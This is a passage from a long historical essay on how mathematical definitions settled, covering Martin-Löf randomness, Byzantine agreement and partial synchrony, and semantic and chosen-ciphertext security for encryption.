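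The war scattered the people who might have continued this work. Wald fled Vienna in 1938 and turned to statistics in the United States, while Ville spent a year in a German prison camp and then moved to other subjects. The American mathematician Joseph Doob made martingales a central tool of probability theory, but their use in defining randomness was forgotten. When Ville received a chair in Paris in 1959, the colleague who reported on his work praised his thesis for helping to clarify measure theory.

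The ideas needed for a better definition were already in print. In answering his critics at Geneva, Wald had suggested strengthening collectives by using rules he called singular, which select infinitely many terms only on a set of sequences with probability zero. In a strong collective, no admitted singular rule selects infinitely many terms. Nobody took this up, but Bienvenu and colleagues point out that if one admits exactly the computable rules, as Church did in 1940, the strong collectives are the same class of sequences that the field adopted after 1966. Lack of demand seems to explain the delay better than lack of ideas.

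### Martin-Löf's tests

Kolmogorov himself reopened the question when he came to think that applying probability to the real world did require an exact account of randomness. In 1965 he measured the complexity of a finite string by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of 50,000 1s has a very short program, whereas the results of 50,000 coin tosses almost certainly have none much shorter than the string itself. Changing the programming language changes the measure by at most a constant. Kolmogorov proposed calling a string random if its complexity is close to the maximum. Most strings qualify because there are far fewer short programs than strings, so fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program more than c bits shorter than itself.

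Per Martin-Löf, a 22-year-old Swede studying in Moscow, tried to extend this to infinite sequences by requiring every initial segment to have nearly maximal complexity. He found that no sequence meets the requirement, because the complexity of the first n terms of any sequence drops below n by about log n for infinitely many n.

So he started instead from statistical tests. A statistician rejects the hypothesis that a coin is fair if the results fall in some set that a fair coin would hit with probability of, say, at most 1/100. Martin-Löf (1966), in *The Definition of Random Sequences*, made this exact. In present-day terms:

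- A test is a series of sets U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, each containing the next, where Uₘ has probability at most 2⁻ᵐ. A single program must list, for each m, finite strings such that Uₘ consists of all infinite sequences that begin with one of them.
- A sequence fails the test if it belongs to every Uₘ.
- A sequence is random if it fails no test.

For example, let Uₘ contain the sequences with a 1 in each of the first m odd-numbered places. Its probability is 2⁻ᵐ, and the sequences that fail the test are those with a 1 in every odd-numbered place. The definition has to require a program because otherwise one could take any sequence and let Uₘ contain every sequence that agrees with it in the first m places, and then no sequence would be random. There are only countably many programs, so the sequences that fail some test have total probability zero.

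Martin-Löf also proved that a single test can replace all the others. A program can list every test by running through all programs and stopping each one just before it would exceed the permitted probability. Call the sets of the i-th test Vⁱ₁, Vⁱ₂, …, and let Uₘ be the union of the sets Vⁱₘ₊ᵢ for all i ≥ 1. Their probabilities add up to at most 2⁻ᵐ⁻¹ + 2⁻ᵐ⁻² + … = 2⁻ᵐ, so the sets Uₘ also form a test, and any sequence that fails one of the listed tests fails this one too. Sequences that are random in this sense obey the law of the iterated logarithm, which excludes Ville's one-sided sequences. Martin-Löf wrote that the definition "seems to satisfy all intuitive requirements".

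Support from other directions came within a decade. The German mathematician Claus-Peter Schnorr brought martingales back around 1970 and proved that a sequence is random in Martin-Löf's sense exactly when no martingale of a certain class grows without bound on it. He and Leonid Levin, a student of Kolmogorov's, also rescued Martin-Löf's first idea, independently of each other, by changing the measure of complexity. In one version, no program may be the beginning of another. If K is complexity measured with such programs, a sequence is random exactly when there is a constant c such that

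K(first n terms) ≥ n − c for every n.

Gregory Chaitin proposed this condition as his own definition in a 1975 paper, and learned from Schnorr, the paper's referee, that it was equivalent to Martin-Löf's. Three informal ideas, that a random sequence is typical, incompressible and unpredictable, had led to the same class of sequences.

### Schnorr's objection

Schnorr was not satisfied with the martingales in his theorem, which need only be approximable from below. This means that a program can produce better and better lower bounds on the gambler's capital without ever showing how close they are. The gambler therefore can't work out how much to stake, and Schnorr asked why the approximations should come from below and not from above. He also objected that the capital might grow too slowly for anyone to notice. More sequences count as random if the martingale has to be computable, and still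 more do if its growth must also exceed some computable rate infinitely often. Sequences in this last and largest class are now called Schnorr random. Tests define the same class if the probability of each Uₘ must be computable.

Schnorr saw a further advantage in his tests, because for each one a program can generate a sequence that passes and so provides a model of the law being tested. Van Lambalgen replied that other kinds of test share this property, and that a computable example may be far too complicated to help anyone picture the law. Schnorr's definition also has the drawback that it allows no universal test. A later result weakens the first objection. Buss and Minnes showed in 2013 that computable strategies do characterise Martin-Löf's class if the gambler may also use chance in placing bets (Zaffora Blando 2015, *From von Mises' Impossibility of a Gambling System to Probabilistic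 Martingales*).

Other critics think Martin-Löf's class is too large. It contains sequences from which one can compute which programs halt, a problem no program can solve. In *Key developments in algorithmic randomness* (2019), Franklin and Porter call a result of this kind counterintuitive. In 2008 Osherson and Weinstein argued for a stricter notion, weak 2-randomness, based on what a learner could detect in a sequence. Zaffora Blando finds neither their case nor Schnorr's conclusive and recommends keeping several definitions.

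Porter (2016), in *On Analogues of the Church–Turing Thesis in Algorithmic Randomness*, goes further and denies that capturing the intuitive conception is the right standard. Many theorems of classical mathematics hold "almost everywhere", meaning that the exceptions have total probability zero. He would judge a definition by whether it captures typicality in this sense. Different theorems may then call for different definitions. For example, *On the close interaction between algorithmic randomness and constructive/computable measure theory* (2018) links theorems with constructive proofs most closely to Schnorr randomness.

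Franklin (2021), in *A Church-Turing Thesis for Randomness?*, accepts that the equivalence results support Martin-Löf's definition in the same way that such results supported the definition of computable functions. But Schnorr randomness also has equivalent definitions by tests and by betting, so agreement between definitions cannot by itself decide between the two. Franklin also examined three properties that one would want random sequences to have. She found that Martin-Löf random sequences do not clearly have them to a greater degree than the rivals, and concluded that consensus is unlikely.

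### Dates and drafts

| | Year | Years from 1919 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date: von Mises asks for a definition | 1919 | 0 |
| First formal attempt: his two axioms | 1919 | 0 |
| Lasting definition: Martin-Löf | 1966 | 47 |
| Acceptance: van Lambalgen's thesis | 1987 | 68 |

Work on defining random sequences was idle for about half of the 47 years before Martin-Löf's lasting definition. The acceptance date given here may be too late, since the main equivalences between his definition and others were known by 1975.

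The definition went through three broken drafts: von Mises's axioms, which no sequence could satisfy if every function counted as a rule; Copeland's definition and its equivalents, which admitted predictable sequences; and the version by Wald and Church, which admitted Ville's sequences. Wald's and Church's work counts as one draft because Church filled a gap that Wald had left. The count excludes Ville's own proposal, because he never settled which martingales to admit, and Martin-Löf's first idea, because he dropped it before proposing it. On a strict reading, von Mises's axioms might not count as a formal definition either, because they left a term undefined. Without them, the first attempt is Copeland's, nine years after the start, and there were two broken drafts.

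Martin-Löf's definition of randomness is also less firmly accepted than Turing's definition of computability. Turing reported in 1948 that logicians agreed his definition was correct, whereas van Lambalgen wrote only that Martin-Löf's was "the one most generally accepted", in a chapter that also discusses its rivals. Variants of the Turing machine all compute the same functions, but Franklin and Porter note that changing a technical detail of Martin-Löf's definition often produces a different class of sequences. Probabilists can work from Kolmogorov's axioms whichever class is right.

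## Agreement among faulty computers

In the 1970s NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins. Crews of existing airliners could take over if a computer failed, but the new aircraft would depend on computer-driven controls for safety, so NASA paid for research on making the computers reliable enough. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) describes one such system, designed at SRI International, a research institute in California. The target was a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour on a ten-hour flight. Nobody can measure a rate that low by testing, so the designers set out to prove mathematically that the system met the target. The proof required an exact account of what a faulty part might do.

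An older puzzle had already shown that separate parties may be unable to agree. Two generals must either both attack or both retreat, but they can communicate only through messengers, who may never arrive. Unless the generals settled the matter in advance, no finite exchange of messages can guarantee that they agree. Suppose some plan did guarantee it, and choose the one that needs the fewest messages. Its last message might get lost, so the plan must also work without that message, which contradicts the choice of a plan with the fewest. In this puzzle the generals are reliable but the messengers are not. The designers of SIFT had the opposite problem, since they could duplicate the connections between computers, but any of the computers might fail.

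### How one faulty clock defeats two good ones

SIFT runs each task on several computers, and a computer that needs the result takes a majority vote, usually two out of three. The computers must stay synchronized to within about 50 microseconds, so they have to keep correcting their clocks. The traditional method used three clocks. Each clock read the other two and set itself to the median of the three times. If one clock is faulty, the median either equals a good clock's time or falls between the two good clocks' times, so the method looks safe.

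That argument assumes that everyone reads the same time from the faulty clock. Wensley and colleagues describe a case where they don't. Clock A's pulse comes slightly before clock B's, and clock C is faulty. C's pulse is so degraded that A detects it just before its own pulse, while B detects it just after its own. A therefore detects the order C, A, B, and B detects A, B, C. Each clock's own pulse is in the middle of the order it detects, so neither makes a correction, and A and B drift apart until the system fails. This requires only a weak signal and two slightly different detectors. The designers could not dismiss the case, because they had resolved to exclude only failures that they could prove sufficiently improbable.

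### Stating the problem

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, admitted that the SIFT project had at first "naively assumed" that simple majority voting would be enough. They replaced that assumption with an exact problem. There are n processors, at most m of them faulty, and each has a private value, such as a clock time or a sensor reading. They exchange messages in pairs, and the receiver always knows who sent a message. An algorithm achieves interactive consistency if every working processor ends up with a list of n values such that

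- all working processors have the same list, and
- the entry for each working processor is its actual private value.

The entry for a faulty processor may be anything, as long as every working processor records the same value. The working processors can then apply the same averaging rule to the same list and get the same answer. Leslie Lamport later wrote that he thought the paper by Pease and colleagues contained the first precise statement of the consensus problem.

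Two years later the same three researchers restated it as a story, partly to attract attention. Lamport had noticed how popular a puzzle about dining philosophers became because of its story. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), generals camped around a city must settle on a plan by messenger, although some are traitors. The loyal generals should all adopt the same plan, and a few traitors should not be able to make them adopt a bad one. Lamport and colleagues found the second goal hard to formalise, because it requires saying what a bad plan is, and they did not try. They considered instead how a single commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and required two things, which later writers call agreement and validity:

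- Agreement: all loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
- Validity: if the commander is loyal, every loyal lieutenant obeys the order he sends.

Each general takes a turn as commander and sends his opinion, and then they all combine the opinions by the same rule, such as a majority vote. A few traitors can swing the vote only if the loyal generals are almost evenly divided, and Lamport and colleagues argued that neither plan could be called bad in that case.

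### Three generals and one traitor

Suppose there are three generals, one of whom may be a traitor, and the only orders are "attack" and "retreat". Lieutenant 1 might be in either of these situations:

- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant 2 is a traitor and tells Lieutenant 1 that his order was to retreat.
- The commander is a traitor. He orders Lieutenant 1 to attack and Lieutenant 2 to retreat, and Lieutenant 2 truthfully reports this.

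Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages either way. Validity requires him to attack if the commander is loyal, so he also attacks if the commander is a traitor. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey whatever order he receives directly, so he retreats. The two loyal lieutenants then act differently, which violates agreement. More rounds of messages do not help, because a traitor can lie consistently.

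Lamport and colleagues warned readers to distrust this kind of informal reasoning, since they had seen equally plausible proofs of false results, and referred them to the rigorous proof of 1980. They also showed that three generals would still fail if the lieutenants only had to attack within ten minutes of each other, because a method for agreeing roughly on a time would also let them agree on a plan, with one o'clock meaning "attack" and two o'clock meaning "retreat".

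The same limit applies to larger groups, where coping with m traitors takes at least 3m + 1 generals. If 3m generals were enough, three generals could each play the parts of m of them. One traitor among the three would control at most m parts, so three generals could cope with one traitor, which is impossible.

That number is also enough. With four generals, the commander sends his order to three lieutenants, who tell one another what they received. Each lieutenant then obeys the majority of the three reports, or a fixed default if there is no majority. If the commander is loyal, at least two of the three reports are correct. If he is the traitor, all the lieutenants are loyal and have the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

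Unforgeable signatures remove the limit. Lieutenant 2 can no longer invent an order to retreat. If the commander signs two conflicting orders, the lieutenants can show them to each other and fall back on the same default. The loyal lieutenants then agree on the order however many traitors there are. Lamport later complained that engineers rule out this solution because digital signatures take too much computation. When faults are random, a signature only has to withstand accidents, not a clever forger, so a code that takes much less computation would do.

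### Milder faults

A Byzantine fault now means that a computer may do anything at all, including sending different reports to different recipients. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988), in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*, place it at the end of a list of four, in order of severity:

- Crash, which they call fail-stop: the computer works correctly until it stops for good. A well-known result presented in 1983 already used this model.
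- Omission: the computer follows its instructions, but some of the messages it sends or should receive are lost.
- Byzantine with signatures: the computer may do anything except forge another's signature. Pease and colleagues had introduced this restriction in 1980.
- Byzantine without signatures: the original model of 1980.

The milder models let designers use fewer computers if they are willing to assume that parts fail only by crashing or omitting messages. These models did not correct the Byzantine model, because an algorithm that survives Byzantine faults also survives crashes and omissions.

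### Why timing needed its own definition

The solutions of 1980 and 1982 require computers to detect missing messages, which they can do only if there is a known limit on how long messages take. An asynchronous system has no such limit. Its computers run at any speed and its messages take any length of time, although all of them eventually arrive. The other computers therefore cannot distinguish a crashed computer from a very slow one. In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985) proved that no deterministic algorithm can guarantee a decision in such a system if even one computer may crash.

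They asked for very little. Each computer starts with 0 or 1, all that decide must decide alike, both outcomes must be possible, and at least one computer must eventually decide. They considered only runs in which at most one computer stops and the rest keep taking steps and receiving their messages, which is a fairness assumption. Call a state of the system open if it can still lead to either outcome. The proof has three steps:

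1. Some starting state is open. Otherwise, take a starting state that leads to 0 and change one computer's input at a time until the result is one that leads to 1. At some point, changing the input of a single computer p changes the outcome. But p might crash before sending anything, and the others would then behave identically in both cases.
2. From an open state, some sequence of events delivers any given waiting message and still leaves the state open. Otherwise there would be two states, one step apart, such that delivering the message to its recipient p settles the outcome as 0 in one and as 1 in the other. If the step between them takes place at another computer, the step and the delivery can happen in either order with the same result, which is a contradiction. If it takes place at p, suppose that p pauses. The others must decide without it, since it may have crashed, but p's delayed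 steps could still lead to either outcome.
3. Repeating the second step delivers every message and keeps every computer running, yet nobody ever decides.

Fischer and colleagues saw a need for more realistic models of timing, or for weaker requirements, such as reaching a decision only with probability 1. They did not conclude that agreement is impossible in practice.

Dwork and colleagues supplied such a model, in a conference paper in 1984 and in full in 1988. They called a system's communication partially synchronous in either of two cases:

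- There is a limit on message delay, but nobody knows it in advance.
- The limit is known, but it holds only from some unknown moment onwards.

A designer cannot solve this problem by guessing a limit and treating any computer that exceeds it as faulty. If the guess is too low, all the computers may soon count as faulty, and the definition of consensus places no requirements on faulty computers. Dwork and colleagues instead separated safety from progress. Correct computers must never disagree, however late the messages are, but they need to reach a decision only if the network eventually becomes stable. For computers that run in step, the table gives the smallest number needed to tolerate t faults under each assumption about message delay.

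| Fault | Known limit on delay | Partial synchrony | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash or omission | no minimum | 2t + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine with signatures | no minimum | 3t + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine | 3t + 1 | 3t + 1 | impossible |

Under partial synchrony, if there are only 2t computers and up to t can crash, each half could wrongly treat the other as crashed and decide without it. Signatures no longer reduce the number of computers needed.

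In 1996 Tushar Chandra and Sam Toueg described what a system must provide without mentioning time. They gave each computer a failure detector, a component that lists the computers it suspects of having crashed and is sometimes wrong. One of their definitions requires that every working computer eventually suspects every crashed one permanently, and that from some moment on no computer suspects one particular working computer. This is enough for consensus if a majority of the computers work. In another paper that year, they and Vassos Hadzilacos proved that no weaker information about crashes is enough.

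Researchers still propose new timing models. *Byzantine Consensus in the Random Asynchronous Model* (2025) assumes that messages arrive in a random order instead of one chosen by an adversary. Under a weak form of validity, the computers then agree with high probability even if all but two of them are faulty.

### Which decisions are valid

A definition of consensus needs more than agreement and termination (the requirement that every working computer eventually decides), because computers that always decide 0 satisfy both. A validity condition rules this out by linking the decision to the proposals, but researchers have never settled on a single validity condition. In 1982, Lamport and colleagues set aside the question of what makes a plan bad, and researchers are still dealing with it.

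Suppose that three working computers propose the sensor readings 10, 11 and 12, while a faulty fourth proposes 900. Several conditions in the literature still permit them to decide on 900:

| Condition | Requirement | Is 900 allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak validity | If no computer is faulty and all propose v, the decision is v | Yes |
| Strong validity | If all working computers propose v, the decision is v | Yes |
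| Correct-proposal validity | The decision is some working computer's proposal | No |
| Convex-hull validity | The decision lies within the range of the working computers' proposals | No |
| External validity | The decision passes a fixed test, such as carrying a valid signature | Depends on the test |

The choice of validity condition affects how many faults can be tolerated. When message delays have a known limit and signatures are available, a single sender can broadcast a value consistently despite any number of faults. But Cohen, Keidar and Spiegelman (2022) point out in *Make Every Word Count* that strong validity requires a majority of working computers. If half propose 0 and half propose 1, nobody can tell which half is faulty. They also introduce unique validity, which allows a default decision only when more than one valid value exists.

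Even the names of the validity conditions are unsettled. *Recursive Energy Efficient Agreement* (2026) uses "strong validity" for what the table calls correct-proposal validity. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025) uses "weak validity" for something close to the table's strong validity. *A Simple Phase-King Protocol with Predictions* (2026) defines the problem by validity, agreement and termination, and uses "validity" to mean the table's strong validity.

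In 2023, 43 years after the agreement problem first appeared, Civit, Gilbert and colleagues knew of no earlier in-depth study of the validity condition. Their paper, *On the Validity of Consensus*, treated a validity condition as a function from the working computers and their proposals to the set of admissible decisions. This allowed them to ask which conditions an algorithm can meet under partial synchrony with Byzantine faults.

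Correct-proposal validity shows how their test works. Suppose that three of four computers propose 10, 11 and 12 and the fourth is silent. The three cannot wait for it, because it may have crashed. But it may only be slow, and then any one of the three may be faulty. Whichever value they choose might have come from the faulty computer, so no algorithm can guarantee correct-proposal validity here. Strong validity passes, because at least two working computers must have proposed different values, and it then allows any decision.

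In general, with n computers of which up to t are faulty, Civit and colleagues proved the following:

- If n ≤ 3t, an algorithm can meet only trivial conditions, those under which some decision is always admissible.
- If n > 3t, an algorithm can meet a condition exactly when a computable rule can take the proposals of any n − t computers and pick a value that is admissible in every situation consistent with them.
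- Every non-trivial condition requires a number of messages that grows at least as fast as t².

Later that year, *All Byzantine Agreement Problems are Expensive* (Civit, Gilbert and colleagues, 2023) extended the classification to systems with known delays. It also showed that weak validity gives the easiest non-trivial version of the problem, and that even this version can require at least t²/32 messages.

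These results establish which conditions are achievable and the minimum resources they require, but not which one a designer should choose. They also leave out external validity, which blockchains use to reject improper transactions, because it tests the decided value itself, while the results cover only conditions defined as functions of the working computers' proposals. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026) considers a harder case, in which a decision's acceptability depends on its meaning and may be too vague or context-dependent for any fixed test. A committee of AI agents then has to judge the decision, but its members may all make the same mistake and certify a bad one, which no consensus protocol can exclude without a definition of "bad".

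### Dates and drafts

The fault model and the timing model have separate histories:

| | Fault model | Timing model |
|---|---|---|
| Starting date | 1977 | 1983 |
| First formal attempt | 1978 | 1984 |
| Lasting definition | 1980 | 1988 |
| Acceptance | 1982 | 2007 |
| Years from start to lasting definition | 3 | 5 |
| Years from start to acceptance | 5 | 24 |

Lamport credits colleagues at SRI with formulating the agreement problem before he joined, which was in 1977 according to *My Writings* (Lamport, 2017), so the starting date may be a little earlier. The 1978 paper on SIFT stated the two conditions for clocks, and the 1980 paper stated them in general. Dolev and colleagues (1982) were already improving the algorithms and treating "Byzantine agreement", "unanimity" and "interactive consistency" as names for the same thing. The timing problem dates from March 1983, when Fischer and colleagues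 first presented their proof.

The two acceptance dates rest on different kinds of evidence. The date for partial synchrony is the year of its Dijkstra Prize, an award for influential papers in distributed computing. The citation, *The 2007 Edsger W. Dijkstra Prize in Distributed Computing* (DISC, 2007), credits the model with giving practitioners "the right tool for building fault tolerant systems". Specialists had probably accepted the model long before then. The 1980 paper won the same prize in 2005, so judged by prizes alone, the fault model would have taken 28 years to gain acceptance and partial synchrony 24.

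Engineers learned of the fault model later than specialists did. A former Boeing employee told Lamport in 1997 that he had come across the work in 1986, and that Boeing's passenger aircraft designers took it into account as a result. He said that the people working on Boeing's military aircraft and on the space station in the late 1980s and early 1990s did not understand the problem.

Strictly, neither history contains a broken draft. The belief that three clocks could tolerate one fault was wrong, but the error came from an unstated assumption about faults, not from a proposed definition. Fischer and colleagues stated exactly what agreement without timing limits would require, but only to prove that no algorithm could meet it. A looser count would include both cases, giving each model one broken draft. The different validity conditions do not count because they are rival definitions.

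## Secure encryption, from Shannon to chosen-ciphertext security

People used ciphers for centuries before anyone stated exactly what a good one achieves. Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, did so in 1949, in a paper that grew out of a classified report he had written in 1945, according to Diffie (2015). Shannon called a cipher perfectly secret if intercepting an encrypted message, or ciphertext, leaves the enemy's estimate of its contents unchanged. For every message m and ciphertext c,

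Pr[the message is m, given ciphertext c] = Pr[the message is m].

The one-time pad meets this definition. The sender and receiver share a key, a random string of bits as long as the message, and the sender flips each message bit where the key has a 1. For any ciphertext, exactly one key would have produced it from each message of that length, so seeing the ciphertext makes none of those messages more likely than before.

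The drawback is that the key must be at least as long as the message. In a perfectly secret cipher, any given ciphertext must be a possible encryption of every message. Each key decrypts it to only one message, so there must be at least as many keys as messages. The parties also cannot reuse the pad, because anyone who combines two ciphertexts made with the same pad cancels the key and learns exactly where the two messages differ.

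### Public keys and the yes/no message

In *New Directions in Cryptography* (1976), Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed that each user publish an encryption key and keep a matching decryption key private, so that strangers could write to each other without first sharing a secret. No such system can be perfectly secret, because an enemy with unlimited time can encrypt every possible message with the public key until one result matches the ciphertext. Diffie and Hellman therefore relied on tasks that are "computationally infeasible" for an eavesdropper, such as working out the private key from the public one. They suggested techniques for building such a system but called the problem "still largely open".

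Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published a solution, RSA, in 1978. A user multiplies two large primes and publishes the product n and an exponent s. To encrypt a message m, a sender computes the remainder when mˢ is divided by n. Someone who knows the primes can easily recover m, but nobody has published a fast way to recover it without them on an ordinary computer. RSA is an example of a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert without extra information.

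Encryption can be hard to invert and still be insecure, so "hard to invert" is too weak a definition of security. Suppose an eavesdropper knows that a message is either "yes" or "no". RSA always encrypts the same message in the same way, and the encryption key is public, so the eavesdropper can encrypt both words and see which result matches the intercepted ciphertext, without inverting anything.

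Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali, then graduate students at Berkeley, raised two general objections. A function that is hard to invert in general may be easy to invert on special messages, and it may reveal part of a message even if it hides the whole. They compared this to covering one's face with a handkerchief, which doesn't hide one's identity from close friends and still lets strangers see one's height and hair.

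The first objection applied even to a system that came with a proof. Michael Rabin had modified RSA by using the exponent s = 2, and proved that reading messages was as hard as factoring n. His proof supposes a device that finds square roots modulo n. The device is given the remainder of i² for a random number i. Each such square has four roots, so half the time the device returns a root other than i and −i, which reveals a factor of n. However, *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information* (Goldwasser and Micali, 1982) pointed out that the device might work only on squares of English sentences. It would then return the sentence that had been squared, which is no help in factoring, and would almost always fail on the square of a random number, because so few numbers encode sentences. An eavesdropper could therefore read all English messages and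 still be unable to factor n.

Exponentiation modulo a prime can leak part of its input. For a suitable prime p and base g, recovering x from the remainder of gˣ on division by p is thought to be hard, but finding the last bit of x is easy, because x is even exactly when the remainder is a square modulo p, which can be tested quickly. Hiding the answer in the yes/no message as one agreed bit of a long random number is therefore not reliably safe, since the function may conceal the number as a whole but reveal that bit. Every deterministic public-key scheme leaks something, because anyone can check whether the ciphertext ends in 0, and under a given public key this is a property of the message.

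Goldwasser and Micali cared about partial leaks because they wanted a secure way to play poker over the telephone. The game is spoiled if a player learns even the suit of a hidden card, and Richard Lipton had found that an earlier scheme for telephone poker leaked one bit per card.

### Semantic security

They made encryption random, so that each message has many encryptions. The receiver publishes n and a number y that is not a square modulo n, though no quick test shows this. To encrypt a bit, the sender picks a random x and sends x² mod n for a 0 or yx² mod n for a 1. The receiver, who knows the factors of n, can tell squares from non-squares, and nobody knows how to do so efficiently without the factors. The drawback is that each bit of the message becomes a number as long as n.

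In 1982 Goldwasser and Micali also proposed a definition. Suppose a yes/no property is easy to compute from the message and is true with probability p, where p is at least one half. An adversary who ignores the ciphertext and always guesses "true" is right with probability p. Under their definition, a scheme is secure if, for every such property, an adversary who reads the ciphertext can do at most negligibly better.

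Goldwasser and Micali (1984), in *Probabilistic Encryption*, extended this to any function f of the message, even one that no program can compute, and called the result semantic security. If p is the probability of the most likely value of f, then for every way of choosing messages,

Pr[the adversary outputs f(m), given the public key and an encryption of m] ≤ p + a negligible amount.

Goldwasser and Micali described semantic security as Shannon's perfect secrecy restricted to adversaries with limited computing time. Because the ciphertext and the public key together determine the message, the definition can't require that the ciphertext contain no information about the message. It requires only that the information be useless to such adversaries without the private key.

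The underlying idea is simulation. Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan explain in *Psst—It's The Definition* (2013) that for every efficient program A that receives the ciphertext, there must be an efficient program A′ that does not receive it and succeeds almost as often. The ciphertext therefore adds almost nothing to what A can find out.

### The indistinguishability game

The simulation condition is hard to check for a new scheme, because it has to hold for every function f, every probability distribution of messages and every success rate p. The 1984 paper also contained a simpler definition. In today's form it is a game:

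1. The adversary receives the public key.
2. The adversary chooses two messages of equal length.
3. A coin toss selects one of them, and the adversary receives its encryption.
4. The adversary guesses which message it was.

A scheme meets this definition if no efficient adversary guesses correctly with probability noticeably above one half. The definition no longer uses the function, the distribution or the second program, and the success rate to beat is always one half. RSA on its own fails because the adversary can encrypt both messages and compare the results with the ciphertext.

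A scheme that fails the game also fails semantic security. If an adversary can tell the encryptions of two messages apart, suppose those are the only messages sent, each half the time. The adversary can then use the ciphertext to identify the message correctly more often than by guessing blindly.

Goldwasser and Micali proved the harder converse. Suppose that a program A, given an encryption of m, outputs f(m) more often than a blind guess would be right. Fix some other message μ. If A always received encryptions of μ instead, its answers would not depend on m, so they could not beat a blind guess. For a fair share of messages m, A must therefore give some answer noticeably more or less often on encryptions of m than on encryptions of μ. An adversary can find such an m by trying random messages and counting A's answers, and then play the game with m and μ. The adversary never has to compute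 f, so the definition can cover functions that no program computes.

They also had to show that their scheme, which encrypts one bit at a time, protects long messages. If an adversary could tell encryptions of two long messages apart, one could change the first message into the second a bit at a time, and at least one of these changes would noticeably alter the adversary's behaviour. The adversary could then tell squares from non-squares, which is assumed to be infeasible.

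Andrew Yao proposed a third definition in 1982, based on information theory. Suppose Alice wants to send Bob a long series of messages in as few bits as possible. A scheme is secure in Yao's sense if she needs just as many bits when Bob already has the encryptions. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, found that the three definitions, as first published, were not equivalent. Goldwasser and Micali had let a system use the probability distribution of the messages when generating its keys. If all n-bit strings were equally likely, a system could use that information to leave 000…0 and 111…1 unencrypted and encrypt everything else properly. The adversary would win the game by choosing those two strings, but the system would still be semantically secure because they almost never occur. Sloan required systems to work without information about the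 distribution, which made all three definitions equivalent. He took this as evidence that the right definition had been found, much as Church had argued for computability fifty years earlier.

Sloan also noticed that earlier work had neglected whether the message may depend on the key. It cannot if the receiver generates a key only after the sender has a message ready, but it can if keys are listed in a public directory, and a user might even encrypt the private key itself. Goldwasser and Micali's proof does not cover that case. Sloan therefore gave separate definitions for the two situations, and the three versions agree within each.

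### Attackers who can obtain decryptions

All these definitions assume an adversary who only listens. Goldwasser and Micali's own scheme is semantically secure, but it fails against an attacker who can get other ciphertexts decrypted. Suppose the attacker intercepts a number e that encrypts one bit. Multiplying e by a random square gives a different number that encrypts the same bit, because a square times a square is a square and a non-square times a square is not. If the attacker can persuade the receiver to decrypt the new number, perhaps by passing it off as a fresh message, the attacker learns the original bit.

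In 1990 Moni Naor and Moti Yung defined security against adversaries who can have ciphertexts of their choice decrypted, but only before they receive the one they want to break, and constructed a scheme that meets the definition. Cryptographers call this a lunchtime attack because it resembles someone using the receiver's computer during a lunch break. In Naor and Yung's construction, the sender encrypts the message under two public keys and adds a proof that reveals only that both ciphertexts contain the same message.

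Charles Rackoff and Daniel Simon removed the time limit in 1991. Their adversary may continue to request decryptions after receiving the challenge ciphertext, for any ciphertext except the challenge itself. This is now the usual meaning of chosen-ciphertext security. In the same year Danny Dolev, Cynthia Dwork and Naor defined a different requirement, non-malleability, which means that nobody can turn a ciphertext into an encryption of a related message, such as a slightly higher bid in an auction.

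Giving an adversary almost unlimited decryptions looked unrealistic until 1998, when Daniel Bleichenbacher attacked a widely deployed RSA standard, PKCS #1. Web servers used it in SSL, the protocol that protected web traffic. The standard required the decrypted text to begin with two particular bytes, and many servers sent an error message if it did not. An attacker holding a ciphertext c could choose a number r and send the server c multiplied by the RSA encryption of r, which decrypts to r times the original message, modulo the public modulus n. The server's response showed whether this product began with the right bytes, and so whether it lay within a certain range. About a million such queries were enough to recover the message, although the server never revealed a decryption. A new version of the standard, published later that year, recommended a different encryption method for new applications.

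Also in 1998, Mihir Bellare, Anand Desai, David Pointcheval and Phillip Rogaway showed that the definitions of indistinguishability and non-malleability are equivalent against adversaries who may request decryptions throughout the attack, but not against weaker adversaries.

### Repairs to the game

Even the rule that the adversary may not submit the challenge ciphertext for decryption can be read in several ways. A definition can consider only adversaries that never break the rule, or it can allow any adversary and disqualify those that break it. It can also apply the rule to the whole game or only after the challenge appears, which matters if an adversary happens to submit a ciphertext that later turns out to be the challenge. Bellare, Dennis Hofheinz and Eike Kiltz examined the four combinations and found that they are not all equivalent for public-key encryption. In *An Obsession with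 Definitions*, Rogaway (2019) suggests another approach, in which the game withholds an answer whenever the scheme's correctness already determines it.

A more serious problem appeared in 2021, in homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. One popular scheme, CKKS, works with approximate numbers, adding a small random error to each message and treating it like rounding. Baiyu Li and Daniele Micciancio showed that CKKS passes the basic indistinguishability game but that anyone who sees decrypted results can recover the private key. A ciphertext is a pair (a, b), and decrypting it gives b + as, where s is the private key. Someone who knows a, b and the result, including the error, has a linear equation for s. The basic game didn't include decrypted results because, in an exact scheme, an eavesdropper who knows the inputs learns nothing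 new from a correct result.

Li and Micciancio therefore proposed a stronger game, in which the adversary also sees the decrypted results of honest computations. In 2022 they and two colleagues showed how to meet this standard by adding more noise to the results. Two groups reported in 2024 that supposedly exact schemes can fail it too, because they occasionally decrypt incorrectly and the errors reveal the key. Researchers have since defined notions between this one and full chosen-ciphertext security. No homomorphic scheme can achieve the latter, because an adversary can compute a new ciphertext from the challenge and ask for its decryption.

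### Definitions that nobody knew were missing

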